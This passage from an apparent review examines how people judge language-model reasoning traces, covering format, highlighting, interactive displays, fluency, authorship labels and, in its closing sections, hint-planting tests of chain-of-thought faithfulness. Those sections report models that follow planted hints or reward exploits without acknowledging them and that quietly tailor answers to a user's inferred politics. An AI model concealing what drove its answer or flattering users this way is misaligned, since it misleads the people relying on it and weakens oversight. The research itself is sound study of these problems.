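The other five students saw no difference between the formats. The counts support only part of Lim, Shin and Hong's conclusion that people prefer plans and subproblems but check plain chains better, and that the preferred formats lead to false alarms and poorly calibrated trust.

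The false-alarm rate was 7.7% for chains (2 of 26 traces) and 20.8% for subproblems (5 of 24). With so few traces, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if students were equally good with both formats. The team also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these students may have been unsure rather than convinced they had found an error.

Chains and subproblems also had different mixes of tasks. For the factual questions, the team inserted errors only into subproblems and templates, where they could alter a fact cleanly, so every chain that answered a factual question was correct. If a third of the students got factual questions, as the balanced assignment suggests, about 17 of the 26 correct chains answered them. The share was probably smaller for subproblems. Chains and plans had roughly the same mix, so comparing them is fairer, but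 the gap between them is again only three traces.

The evidence that students locate errors better in chains is more convincing. The published figure of 95.5% covers only the 22 faulty chains in which students marked a step, and they picked the right one in 21. Across all faulty traces, including those where they missed the error or could not place it, students found the faulty step in 88% of chains, 73% of subproblem traces and 50% of plans. The difference between chains and plans is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between chains and subproblems could be. The result for plans may be low partly because the same operation can appear in both the plan and its execution, and a student who marked the wrong one would have been counted as failing to find the error.

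Depending on the format, students noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the faulty traces, with chains having the lowest rate. The d′ values calculated from the counts range from 2.2 for subproblems to 2.9 for direct answers, with chains at 2.8, and differences this size could easily be due to chance. Finding the exact step helps people correct the reasoning, but to accept or reject an answer they only need to notice that there is an error. The study gives no good reason to think that the format affects whether they notice one.

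The design probably made errors unusually easy to notice. Students saw six versions of the same problem, some with a mistake and some without, so they could spot a mistake when two versions contradicted each other. Ordinary users see only one version. The direct answers also can't serve as a no-reasoning comparison. They must have included some working, because students marked the faulty step in ten of them.

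A more basic weakness of the trust ratings is that students gave them for a problem in which all six traces were correct. The team inserted errors only into the problems for the error task. To show that a format makes trust less accurate, the team would have needed ratings of faulty traces too. Lim, Shin and Hong see a risk in students relying heavily on a trace and having little wish to verify it, but high reliance on correct reasoning is not a mistake, and the wish to verify was not especially low. Even plans, which students were least inclined to verify, averaged 2.64 on a scale from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"), which is still on the side of checking.

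The remaining task tested whether structure helps people see how the steps of an argument relate. Students could name a step where the reasoning changed approach in 60% of plans and 64% of templates, but also in 58% of plain chains, which don't mark such changes. They agreed little about which step mattered most, scoring 0.30 for chains, 0.26 for plans and 0.19 for subproblems on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Dividing a problem into labelled parts apparently doesn't show people which parts the answer depends on most.

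Each format also came from a different prompt, so the traces differed in wording, length and detail as well as layout. An experiment that kept the words the same would better isolate the effect of layout.

### Highlighting the facts

In one such experiment, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025, *HoT*) prompted models to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then answer step by step with matching tags around the same facts. The screen showed the tagged phrases in colour, so a reader could trace a number in the answer back to the question. For the plain version, the researchers removed the tags and left the text unchanged.

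The team recruited 63 students, who each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading comprehension questions in either the highlighted or the plain version. Half the answers in the pool were right. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
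| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| c | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

With highlights, students decided about a quarter faster and accepted far more wrong answers and somewhat more right ones. The increase in wrong answers probably isn't due to chance, but the students varied enough that the increase in right answers could easily be. The highlights made them more lenient and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups had the same reasoning in front of them, so this is stronger evidence of persuasion without information than the comparisons between showing and hiding a trace.

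When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a judgement that the answer was incorrect. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look stricter than they were. If they ran out of time in about 7% of their judgements, and students with highlights never did, this could explain the whole difference in right answers accepted. It could explain the whole difference in wrong answers accepted only if students without highlights ran out of time on nearly four in ten wrong answers, which seems unlikely because they took 62 seconds on average.

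The team argue that highlights still help overall, because models are right far more often than wrong. They estimate that highlights would raise the share of correct judgements by 3.3 percentage points on average across 17 benchmarks. The estimate also gives highlighting credit for making the models themselves slightly more accurate. For a model of fixed accuracy p, highlights improve the share of correct judgements only if the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones:

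p · 5.7 > (1 − p) · 17.4.

Highlights do more good than harm only if the model is right at least 75% of the time. That threshold rises to 90% if accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Highlights are therefore most harmful on the difficult questions, where people most need help.

The wrong answers that students accepted suggest why highlights mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted two, missed a third later in the passage, and answered two. Another answer used the right highlighted numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights make it easy to check that the facts in an answer match those in the question, and students may have taken a match as a sign that the rest of the reasoning was sound. But a match doesn't show whether the model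 left something out or calculated correctly.

### Interactive displays and graphs

Colour seems to have had the opposite effect when it was part of an interactive display. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 undergraduates solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four displays:

- The plain display was an ordinary chain of steps.
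- The stepwise text display showed one step at a time.
- The code display set out the calculation as lines of simplified code that readers could step through.
- The graph display showed quantities as boxes, joined by lines for the operations that connected them.

The three interactive displays also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers in a panel on the left, and kept each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared. Students judged ten solutions and, when they thought one was wrong, identified the faulty step.

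| | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were reliably more accurate with all three interactive displays than with the plain chain, on both measures of accuracy. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, above the average for any of the displays. A display that merely made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to include nine types of error without tiring people. However, each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms well.

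The results for faulty steps are better evidence, because people can't locate a mistake just by being suspicious. The improvement was also larger on this measure, at 19 percentage points for the graph. Interactive displays probably help people find errors in reasoning they can follow.

It is less clear that the graph itself made the difference. Students did about as well with all three interactive displays, and the gaps between them could be due to chance. The features these displays share, such as the summary and the colours, may account for most of the benefit. The time savings are also uncertain, since no single display was reliably faster than the plain chain. The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The comparisons between displays do have their own figures for accuracy and faulty steps.

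With a plain chain, the students in both experiments were about equally good at spotting wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues' students rejected 72% of them, and Zhou and colleagues' students correctly judged 73.5% of a set of mostly wrong answers. Coloured highlights made Nguyen and colleagues' students worse at this, while an interactive display that included colour made Zhou and colleagues' students better. Colour may help people who are checking each step and make others more willing to accept what they see. The students with highlights had a time limit and only had to accept or reject the answer, so colour could help them decide quickly. The students with interactive displays had no time limit, had to say where the error was, and soon had reason to expect one because most of the answers were wrong. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the interactive displays with equal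 numbers of right and wrong solutions.

These undergraduates could have solved the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues compare them to programmers reviewing someone else's code. The physics reader is in a weaker position because, even if a graph showed her which numbers went into each equation, she would still have to know whether the model had chosen the right equation.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text with a different type of graph, the argument map, which shows a conclusion and its reasons as linked boxes and distinguishes support from objections by line colour and style. In an earlier design study, ten people had tried graphs with full sentences in the boxes, and several complained about the amount of text or the confusing lines. The final version therefore had only a few words in each box and showed the full text when the reader moved the mouse over it.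 The model built the argument map first and derived both the graph and the text from it, which kept their content closely aligned.

In an online experiment with 204 people, showing the reasoning as a graph brought trust closer to the model's accuracy on verbal reasoning problems, particularly on hard questions and among people more inclined to think analytically. On visual reasoning problems, graphs made trust match accuracy less closely. Wang and colleagues consider neither layout better in general and recommend choosing one to suit the task. Perhaps a graph helps readers when they would otherwise have to keep a verbal argument in their heads, but distracts them when they already have a picture to examine.

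Other systems draw the model's reasoning trace as a tree or graph that people can explore. Wang and colleagues point out that two such systems, ReasonGraph and HIPPO, were evaluated in small usability studies, which rarely consider whether people rely on the right answers. Participants who used the visualisations in *ReTrace* (2025) noticed that the model repeated many tasks, and one had not known how much time it spent re-evaluating. If a model repeats itself more when it is failing, showing the repetition could help readers judge the answer, but the participants' comments don't show whether it did.

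### Formats people like, trust and use well

Liking a format, feeling confident in it and using it to find errors don't always go together. In Lim, Shin and Hong's study, plans won the overall vote by 13 to 11, which is too close to show a clear preference. When students answered eight more specific questions, chains got 91 votes in total, plans 87 and subproblems 83. The totals were close, but the votes on individual questions varied widely.

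| Which format was best for... | Chain | Plan | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| understanding how the problem was solved | 21 | 11 | 6 |
| detecting incorrect steps | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| identifying where the reasoning went wrong | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| feeling confident about whether to trust it | 4 | 16 | 15 |

Students were fairly good judges of which formats helped them find errors. They gave chains and subproblems the most votes for detecting and locating mistakes, and they found the faulty step most often in those formats. Their confidence was a worse guide, since plans got the most votes for confidence but students found the faulty step in only half of them.

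Even within this study, the result for trust depends on how the researchers asked about it. Chains had the highest average rating for reliance but got only four votes for confidence. Students gave the rating for one correct piece of reasoning, but they voted at the end, comparing everything they had seen. A developer would therefore choose chains based on the rating but plans based on the vote.

Students in Zhou and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the graph, which also had the best results, and they rated it best for understanding solutions and identifying errors. They were least satisfied with the plain chain, which had the worst results.

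Wang and colleagues found that for verbal reasoning, graphs made people's trust more accurate than text did, but people found them more demanding and less satisfying. For visual reasoning, graphs made people's trust less accurate, but people found them more engaging and helpful. A product that let people choose their favourite layout would therefore tend to give them the less suitable one for both kinds of problem.

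## Why readers miss faults in reasoning

Readers miss some faults even when the layout suits them. Students working through school arithmetic in Zhou and colleagues' graph display still failed to identify the faulty step about one time in seven. Moral and factual arguments involve less calculation, and readers often already have an opinion about the conclusion. Two experiments tested how people respond to faults in such arguments, and their results bear on several explanations psychologists have proposed for why people miss faults.

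### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park and colleagues showed 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person saw one case. The team generated sound reasoning with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and then either left it clean or introduced one of three faults:

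- An omission removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- A contradiction reversed a claim that the reasoning made elsewhere.
- An invention added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

| | Reported a fault | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
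| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About a third of the people who were shown reasoning with a contradiction or a made-up claim did not report it, although the first question asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users are not asked this, so they probably notice fewer errors.

Omissions were the hardest to notice. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invention by looking at the picture. To find an omission, she has to work out what the argument needs and notice that it is missing. But a reader who doesn't report an omission hasn't always overlooked it. People often leave out obvious premises, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step went without saying.

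Knowing what to look for might help readers find faults. When the team asked a model the same general question as the participants, it flagged 31% of omissions. Given definitions of the three faults, it flagged 79%, with no more false alarms than before. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it flagged 90% of omissions but also half of the clean reasoning. The participants got no such instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people would improve in the same way.

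Park and colleagues also argue that omissions are the most common fault in real model reasoning, which would make them more dangerous. This is less certain, because they relied on GPT-5.2 to label the faults, and with the instructions they used, it flagged 20% of reasoning that was known to have none. In one check, it found faults in 23% of its own reasoning, barely more than false alarms alone would produce.

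Average trust fell by 0.9 points for contradictions in the reasoning and 1.0 for inventions, so the abstract's claim that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws" is too strong. Trust also fell by about 0.4 points for omissions, a drop unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper describes trust as largely unchanged in that case.

People who reported a fault in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning. This suggests that people lower their trust when they notice a fault, and that the main problem is that they miss faults. The ratings don't prove this, because people who already distrusted the model may have been more likely to report a fault.

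### Agreement with the conclusion

Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting a fault. The study's design produced part of the first correlation, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people simply trusted whatever they agreed with. In half of the cases, the verdict contradicted the label in the benchmark that the situations came from, and a verdict that most people reject will lower both agreement and trust. The trust question was also about whether people would trust the system to make similar judgements, and someone who thinks the verdict is wrong has a good reason to say no.

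The comparison between the two kinds of verdict is better evidence, because participants did not choose which one they saw.

| | Reported a fault, verdict matched the benchmark | Reported a fault, verdict contradicted it | Trust, verdict matched | Trust, verdict contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
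| Invention | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. When the reasoning had no faults, trust was 2.5 points lower if the verdict contradicted the benchmark than if it matched. When the verdict matched the benchmark, the most damaging fault in the reasoning lowered trust by 1.4 points.

People also reported more faults of every kind when the verdict contradicted the benchmark, but they reported far more faults in clean reasoning too. We can measure how well they told the two apart with d′, counting a reported real fault as a hit and a fault reported in clean reasoning as a false alarm. For contradictions, d′ is 1.9 when the verdict matched the benchmark and 1.5 when it didn't. For omissions, it is 1.3 and 0.6. Disagreement made readers more willing to say that something was wrong, but no better at distinguishing flawed reasoning from clean reasoning.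 The exact values are uncertain because each group had about 100 people, so a false-alarm rate of 4% represents only about four of them.

Some of the false alarms may have been sensible. Sound steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, so a reader who is sure the conclusion is false can infer that there is a fault somewhere, even if she can't find it. In mathematics, an answer key would settle whether she was right about the conclusion, but moral verdicts have no such check. The benchmark's labels record what most annotators thought, so a participant counted as wrong for rejecting a verdict may just have held a minority view.

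A true conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, because bad reasoning can easily reach one. Tests on model reasoning have found that agreeing with the conclusion affects how people judge the reasoning. When the reasoning contradicted itself, nearly half of the people who agreed with the verdict reported no fault. Agreement matters less for the physics reader, who has no opinion about the final number unless it is absurdly large or small.

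### Faulty reasoning for a right answer

A reader who notices a fault in a model's reasoning may not know whether to accept the answer, because it might still be right. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) put 68 people in this position in *Seeing the Reasoning*, probably unintentionally. Each participant saw a model's answers to six factual questions, three with correct reasoning and three with faulty reasoning, and decided whether to accept each answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model answered no. The faulty version of the reasoning stated that Miami is in California, then that it lies on the Atlantic and therefore isn't on the West Coast.

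People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with faulty reasoning. All the answers were apparently right, though the paper doesn't say so outright, because the team varied only the reasoning and both versions supported the answer given in a fact-checking dataset. If they were, people could notice the fault and still be right to accept the answer. Each rejection was then a mistake about the answer, and faulty reasoning led to about 16 more such mistakes in 204 judgements.

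Someone who knows that Miami is in Florida can see that the reasoning is wrong and still accept the answer. Many of the 86% may have done this. Sun and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning seemed correct and consistent with the answer, but the paper doesn't report their replies, so we can't tell how many missed the fault.

For a reader who doesn't know where Miami is, rejecting the answer may be the better judgement even though the answer is right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its reasoning contains a visible fault in 9 of the 90 right answers and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right is then 9 in 15, or 60%, if the reader sees a fault, and 81 in 85, or 95%, if she doesn't. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, she should reject the answers with visible faults and accept the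 others. She will reject nine right answers, but she will do better than if she ignored the faults.

In the experiment, faults in the reasoning had no connection with wrong answers, so rejecting answers because of those faults could only make participants' judgments less accurate. Participants had no way of knowing this. Their lower acceptance is a failure if we score them on these answers, but it may reflect a habit that helps them elsewhere.

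Trust in the model as a whole is easier to assess. It fell from 3.87 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the reasoning was faulty, and that drop was reasonable whether or not the answer was right. A model that puts Miami in California will probably make mistakes about other cities, just as the model with the false rule for landing speeds was wrong at other heights. One participant said of a case where the answer seemed right but the reasoning pointed to a different one, "it made me more wary".

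Sun and colleagues also write that faulty reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning. Their experiment can't support this, because every group had access to the reasoning. One group had to click a button to see it, but how it was presented made no significant difference.

### Confident wording

Both experiments also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, and their results appear to conflict. Park and colleagues changed words within the reasoning, using terms such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in the confident version. People reported a fault in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7 respectively.

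Sun and colleagues added a sentence to the end of otherwise unchanged reasoning, either "I feel very certain about how I think about this question" or a similar statement of doubt. Participants accepted 96% of answers after a statement of certainty, 91% with no statement and 84% after a statement of doubt. Their trust in the system was 3.95, 3.76 and 3.55 out of 5, respectively. Only the statement of doubt reliably changed trust in the information, compared with no statement.

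The difference in design probably explains much of this. "I feel very certain" is a direct claim about how far to trust the reasoning, and Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers respond strongly to such claims. Scattered words such as "clearly" make no such claim, and a reader may not consciously notice them. Sun and colleagues' participants also saw reasoning with expressions of certainty, with expressions of doubt and with neither, all within six questions, which made the contrast obvious. Each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one case and had nothing to compare it with.

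How much a model's confidence sways people also depends on the subject. People who already think a behaviour is wrong are unlikely to change their minds because a model says "definitely". They are more likely to defer to a confident model on a factual question they can't answer.

The studies also measured different things. Sun and colleagues did not report how often people noticed faults, so confident statements may also have made their participants less critical. Park and colleagues' result for trust is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

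The evidence that confident wording makes readers miss faults is weaker than it seems. Park and colleagues describe the percentages for each tone as averages over the three kinds of fault, but people reported those faults in about 58% of cases, well above the figure for any tone, so the averages must also include reasoning without faults. Confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, making people more reluctant to report faults but no worse at noticing them. However, the team say the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that the wording made people miss some real faults.

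Experiments on model reasoning show that confident wording influences readers, but the size and nature of the effect depend on whether the model states its confidence outright. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, acceptance differed by 12 percentage points depending on whether the added sentence expressed certainty or doubt, but by only 8 points between correct and faulty reasoning.

### Ease of reading

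Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have proposed that people treat it as a sign that a statement is true. This rule works reasonably well for human authors, since someone who doesn't understand a subject often writes about it unclearly. But a language model can write clear sentences about a calculation it got wrong.

Users often say that they trust reasoning because it is easy to follow. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people tried a system that detects fake product reviews. They described its prose explanations as easy to follow, and said that the explanations' detail and coherence increased their trust. One of Sun and colleagues' participants trusted an answer more "because I could follow the logic". These comments don't show that ease misled anyone, since readers also check reasoning by following it.

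Some users of the trace diagrams in *ReTrace* had more doubts after seeing the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly, but most said they felt confident because they understood how the model had reached its result. The users judged 50 of 54 answers correctly, so there were too few mistakes to show whether either feeling was a good guide.

The evidence that fluency misleads readers of model reasoning is suggestive at best. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with coloured highlights comes closest to a direct test, because both groups read the same words. Students with highlights decided faster and accepted more wrong answers, as we would expect if they mistook ease of reading for correctness. But the highlights also drew attention to certain facts and away from others, which could have had the same effect. A cleaner test, which no one has yet run, would give people the same right and wrong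 solutions in easy and awkward prose, without highlights.

### The feeling of understanding

Readers may also overrate how well they understand what they have read. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to write out how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

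The physics reader could easily have the same illusion. Each line of the working follows from the one before, so she feels she understands the solution. But without the page, she might not be able to explain why this equation applies and not another. Her feeling of understanding comes from following the steps, but the fault may be in the choice of method, which the steps take for granted.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) links this feeling to trust. It examined charts that show how an AI system reached its decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, people thought they understood the system better and trusted it more, and the rise in felt understanding statistically accounted for at least part of the rise in trust. The finding concerns felt understanding, but if the explanations also improved actual understanding, more trust may have been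 reasonable. The analysis also can't rule out that trusting the system led people to feel they understood it.

A study can show that people overrate their understanding only if it compares how well they think they understand with how well they do on a test. The experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers did this, and the model's explanations raised their confidence much more than their accuracy. This is direct evidence about model explanations, but the sample was very small. The participants also did not try to explain the model's reasoning in their own words, which is how Rozenblit and Keil's experiments exposed the illusion of understanding. Fernandes and colleagues found that enjoyment, rather than trust, predicted how much people overestimated their own scores, so other pleasant feelings may mislead people in a similar way.

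### Reasons with little or no content

A more pessimistic theory is that people respond to the form of a reason and pay little attention to its content. Its best-known support is an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier whether she or he could go first. Some heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard one that gave no information ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

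| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 16 |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 10 of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought that people follow a script for trivial requests and accept any reason, but start to pay attention when a request would inconvenience them.

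The famous result depends on a difference of five people, between 9 and 14 out of 15. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. He concludes that the data are too noisy to support much of what later authors have claimed from them. He also points out that popular accounts leave out the large favours, where the effect disappeared.

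Attempts to repeat the experiment have not supported the theory. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reported three studies at photocopiers in which the content of the reason mattered. Fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick. Two of the studies also compared such reasons with Langer and colleagues' requests, and neither reproduced the original result. This was only a partial replication because Folkes did not use exactly the same conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made their study famous.

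*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a computer program that recommends food. The study split 30 people into three groups, which received a real explanation, an empty one or none. Empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones, but with so few people, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between the two.

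An explanation does not always raise people's opinion of a system, and one that makes no sense to them can lower it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations did not resemble human reasons.

Irrelevant technical detail might persuade readers when an empty reason does not, because it seems to have content. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant statements about the brain. The statements made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts, but did not impress experts. A model's working could have the same effect on the physics reader if it included a unit check or a named theorem that the solution didn't use, since she knows enough to recognise the terms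 but not enough to see that they are irrelevant.

For language models, both ideas are still analogies. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident, which fits either idea, but they did not design the added text to be empty or irrelevant. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, extensive reasoning persuaded people no more than brief reasoning, which they note conflicts with earlier research on persuasion. However, both versions contained a real argument. A direct test would compare a model's actual reasoning with text of the same length that only restates the question, and with a version padded with irrelevant equations.

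### Who seems to have written the argument

Readers also judge an argument by its supposed author. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One, for example, argued that people in Nepal should stick to tradition because fear of snakes has long kept them alive. Each participant saw either no labels or the same authorship label on every comment. The comments were the same under every label.

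| Label | Logic of fallacious comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. People who thought a human was mainly responsible therefore saw much less difference between good and bad arguments. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean they read less carefully, but they were just as confident in their ratings.

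An AI label made little difference compared with no label, and people who saw it were fairly good at recognising fallacies, so this result doesn't suggest that people are too easily impressed by reasoning they know to be a model's. The risk is greater when someone passes a model's reasoning on as their own. If a junior lawyer pastes a model's summary into her memo, it looks to her employer like human work, perhaps with some help from AI, and he may read it less critically than he would in a chat window.

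Nahar and colleagues tested short comments that people had written with AI assistance, not step-by-step solutions by a model, so this too is an analogy. Participants also read an introduction to logical fallacies first, and every second comment contained one, which would make most people more alert to them. The label's effect, nearly a point on a five-point scale, is surprisingly large. Oddly, a human label made fallacies seem more logical but didn't raise the ratings of sound arguments, which had room to rise. The obvious next step is to put the same labels on a model's worked solutions, some right and some wrong, and see which ones people accept.

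## Reasoning that looks transparent and reasoning that is faithful

A reader can find no fault in a model's reasoning and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Readers know whether they could follow the reasoning, and an expert can tell whether it is logically sound, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

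Suppose three models all answer, correctly, that a ball dropped from 20 metres lands at 20 metres per second.

| What the reader sees | Where the answer came from | Easy to follow | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tidy page on which the ball gains 1 metre per second for every metre it falls | A note in the question that a teacher expects 20 | Yes | No | No |
| A correct derivation using calculus she has never learned | The same kind of note | No | Yes | No |
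| A jumble of abbreviations, partly in Chinese, that applies the false rule about metres | The false rule | No | No | Yes |

Someone who deciphered the jumbled reasoning would learn that this model will be wrong about a ball dropped from 45 metres. The correct derivation does not show that the model copied its number and might copy a wrong one next time.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly read what determined a model's answer. Researchers therefore add something to the question that they expect to sway the model, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure:

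1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, the score is 25%, because the 60 answers that didn't switch are excluded.

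A model that is unsure may also choose the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing the method in 2023. They planted cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, and found that the cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the step-by-step explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing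 so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

### Results for newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Averaged over all hints, the score ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Comparisons of scores from different studies therefore don't reliably show whether models have become more faithful.

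Even within Young's study, the score depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. One method searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Word search and panel | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
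| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. In the rest, the model may have noted the opinion and then argued for the same answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Such a trace would fail a strict test of faithfulness, but a reader would still learn from it that someone had suggested the answer.

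People who see only the final response are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, so many responses may have contained little else.

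Assistants that search a user's files can pick up cues from many places besides the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on contested questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received a cue about the user's own leaning, either stated outright or implied by material such as emails. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool.

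Among answers that matched the user's leaning, the team counted those whose reasoning trace contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, such decisions appeared less often when the leaning came from a tool or had to be inferred than when the user stated it in a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A person whose assistant has read her email could therefore get an answer tailored to her politics with no sign of this in the reasoning.

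However, some of the matches may be coincidences. The team paired each question with both leanings, so a model that took sides without considering the user's leaning could still match it up to half the time. Answers matched it in only 43% to 58% of cases. Coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches where the cue had less influence, which could explain part of the gap. The team reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue.

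### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves a very large number of operations, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to answer C. The trace would include arguments that helped produce the answer but omit the professor's opinion, which led the model to look for them.

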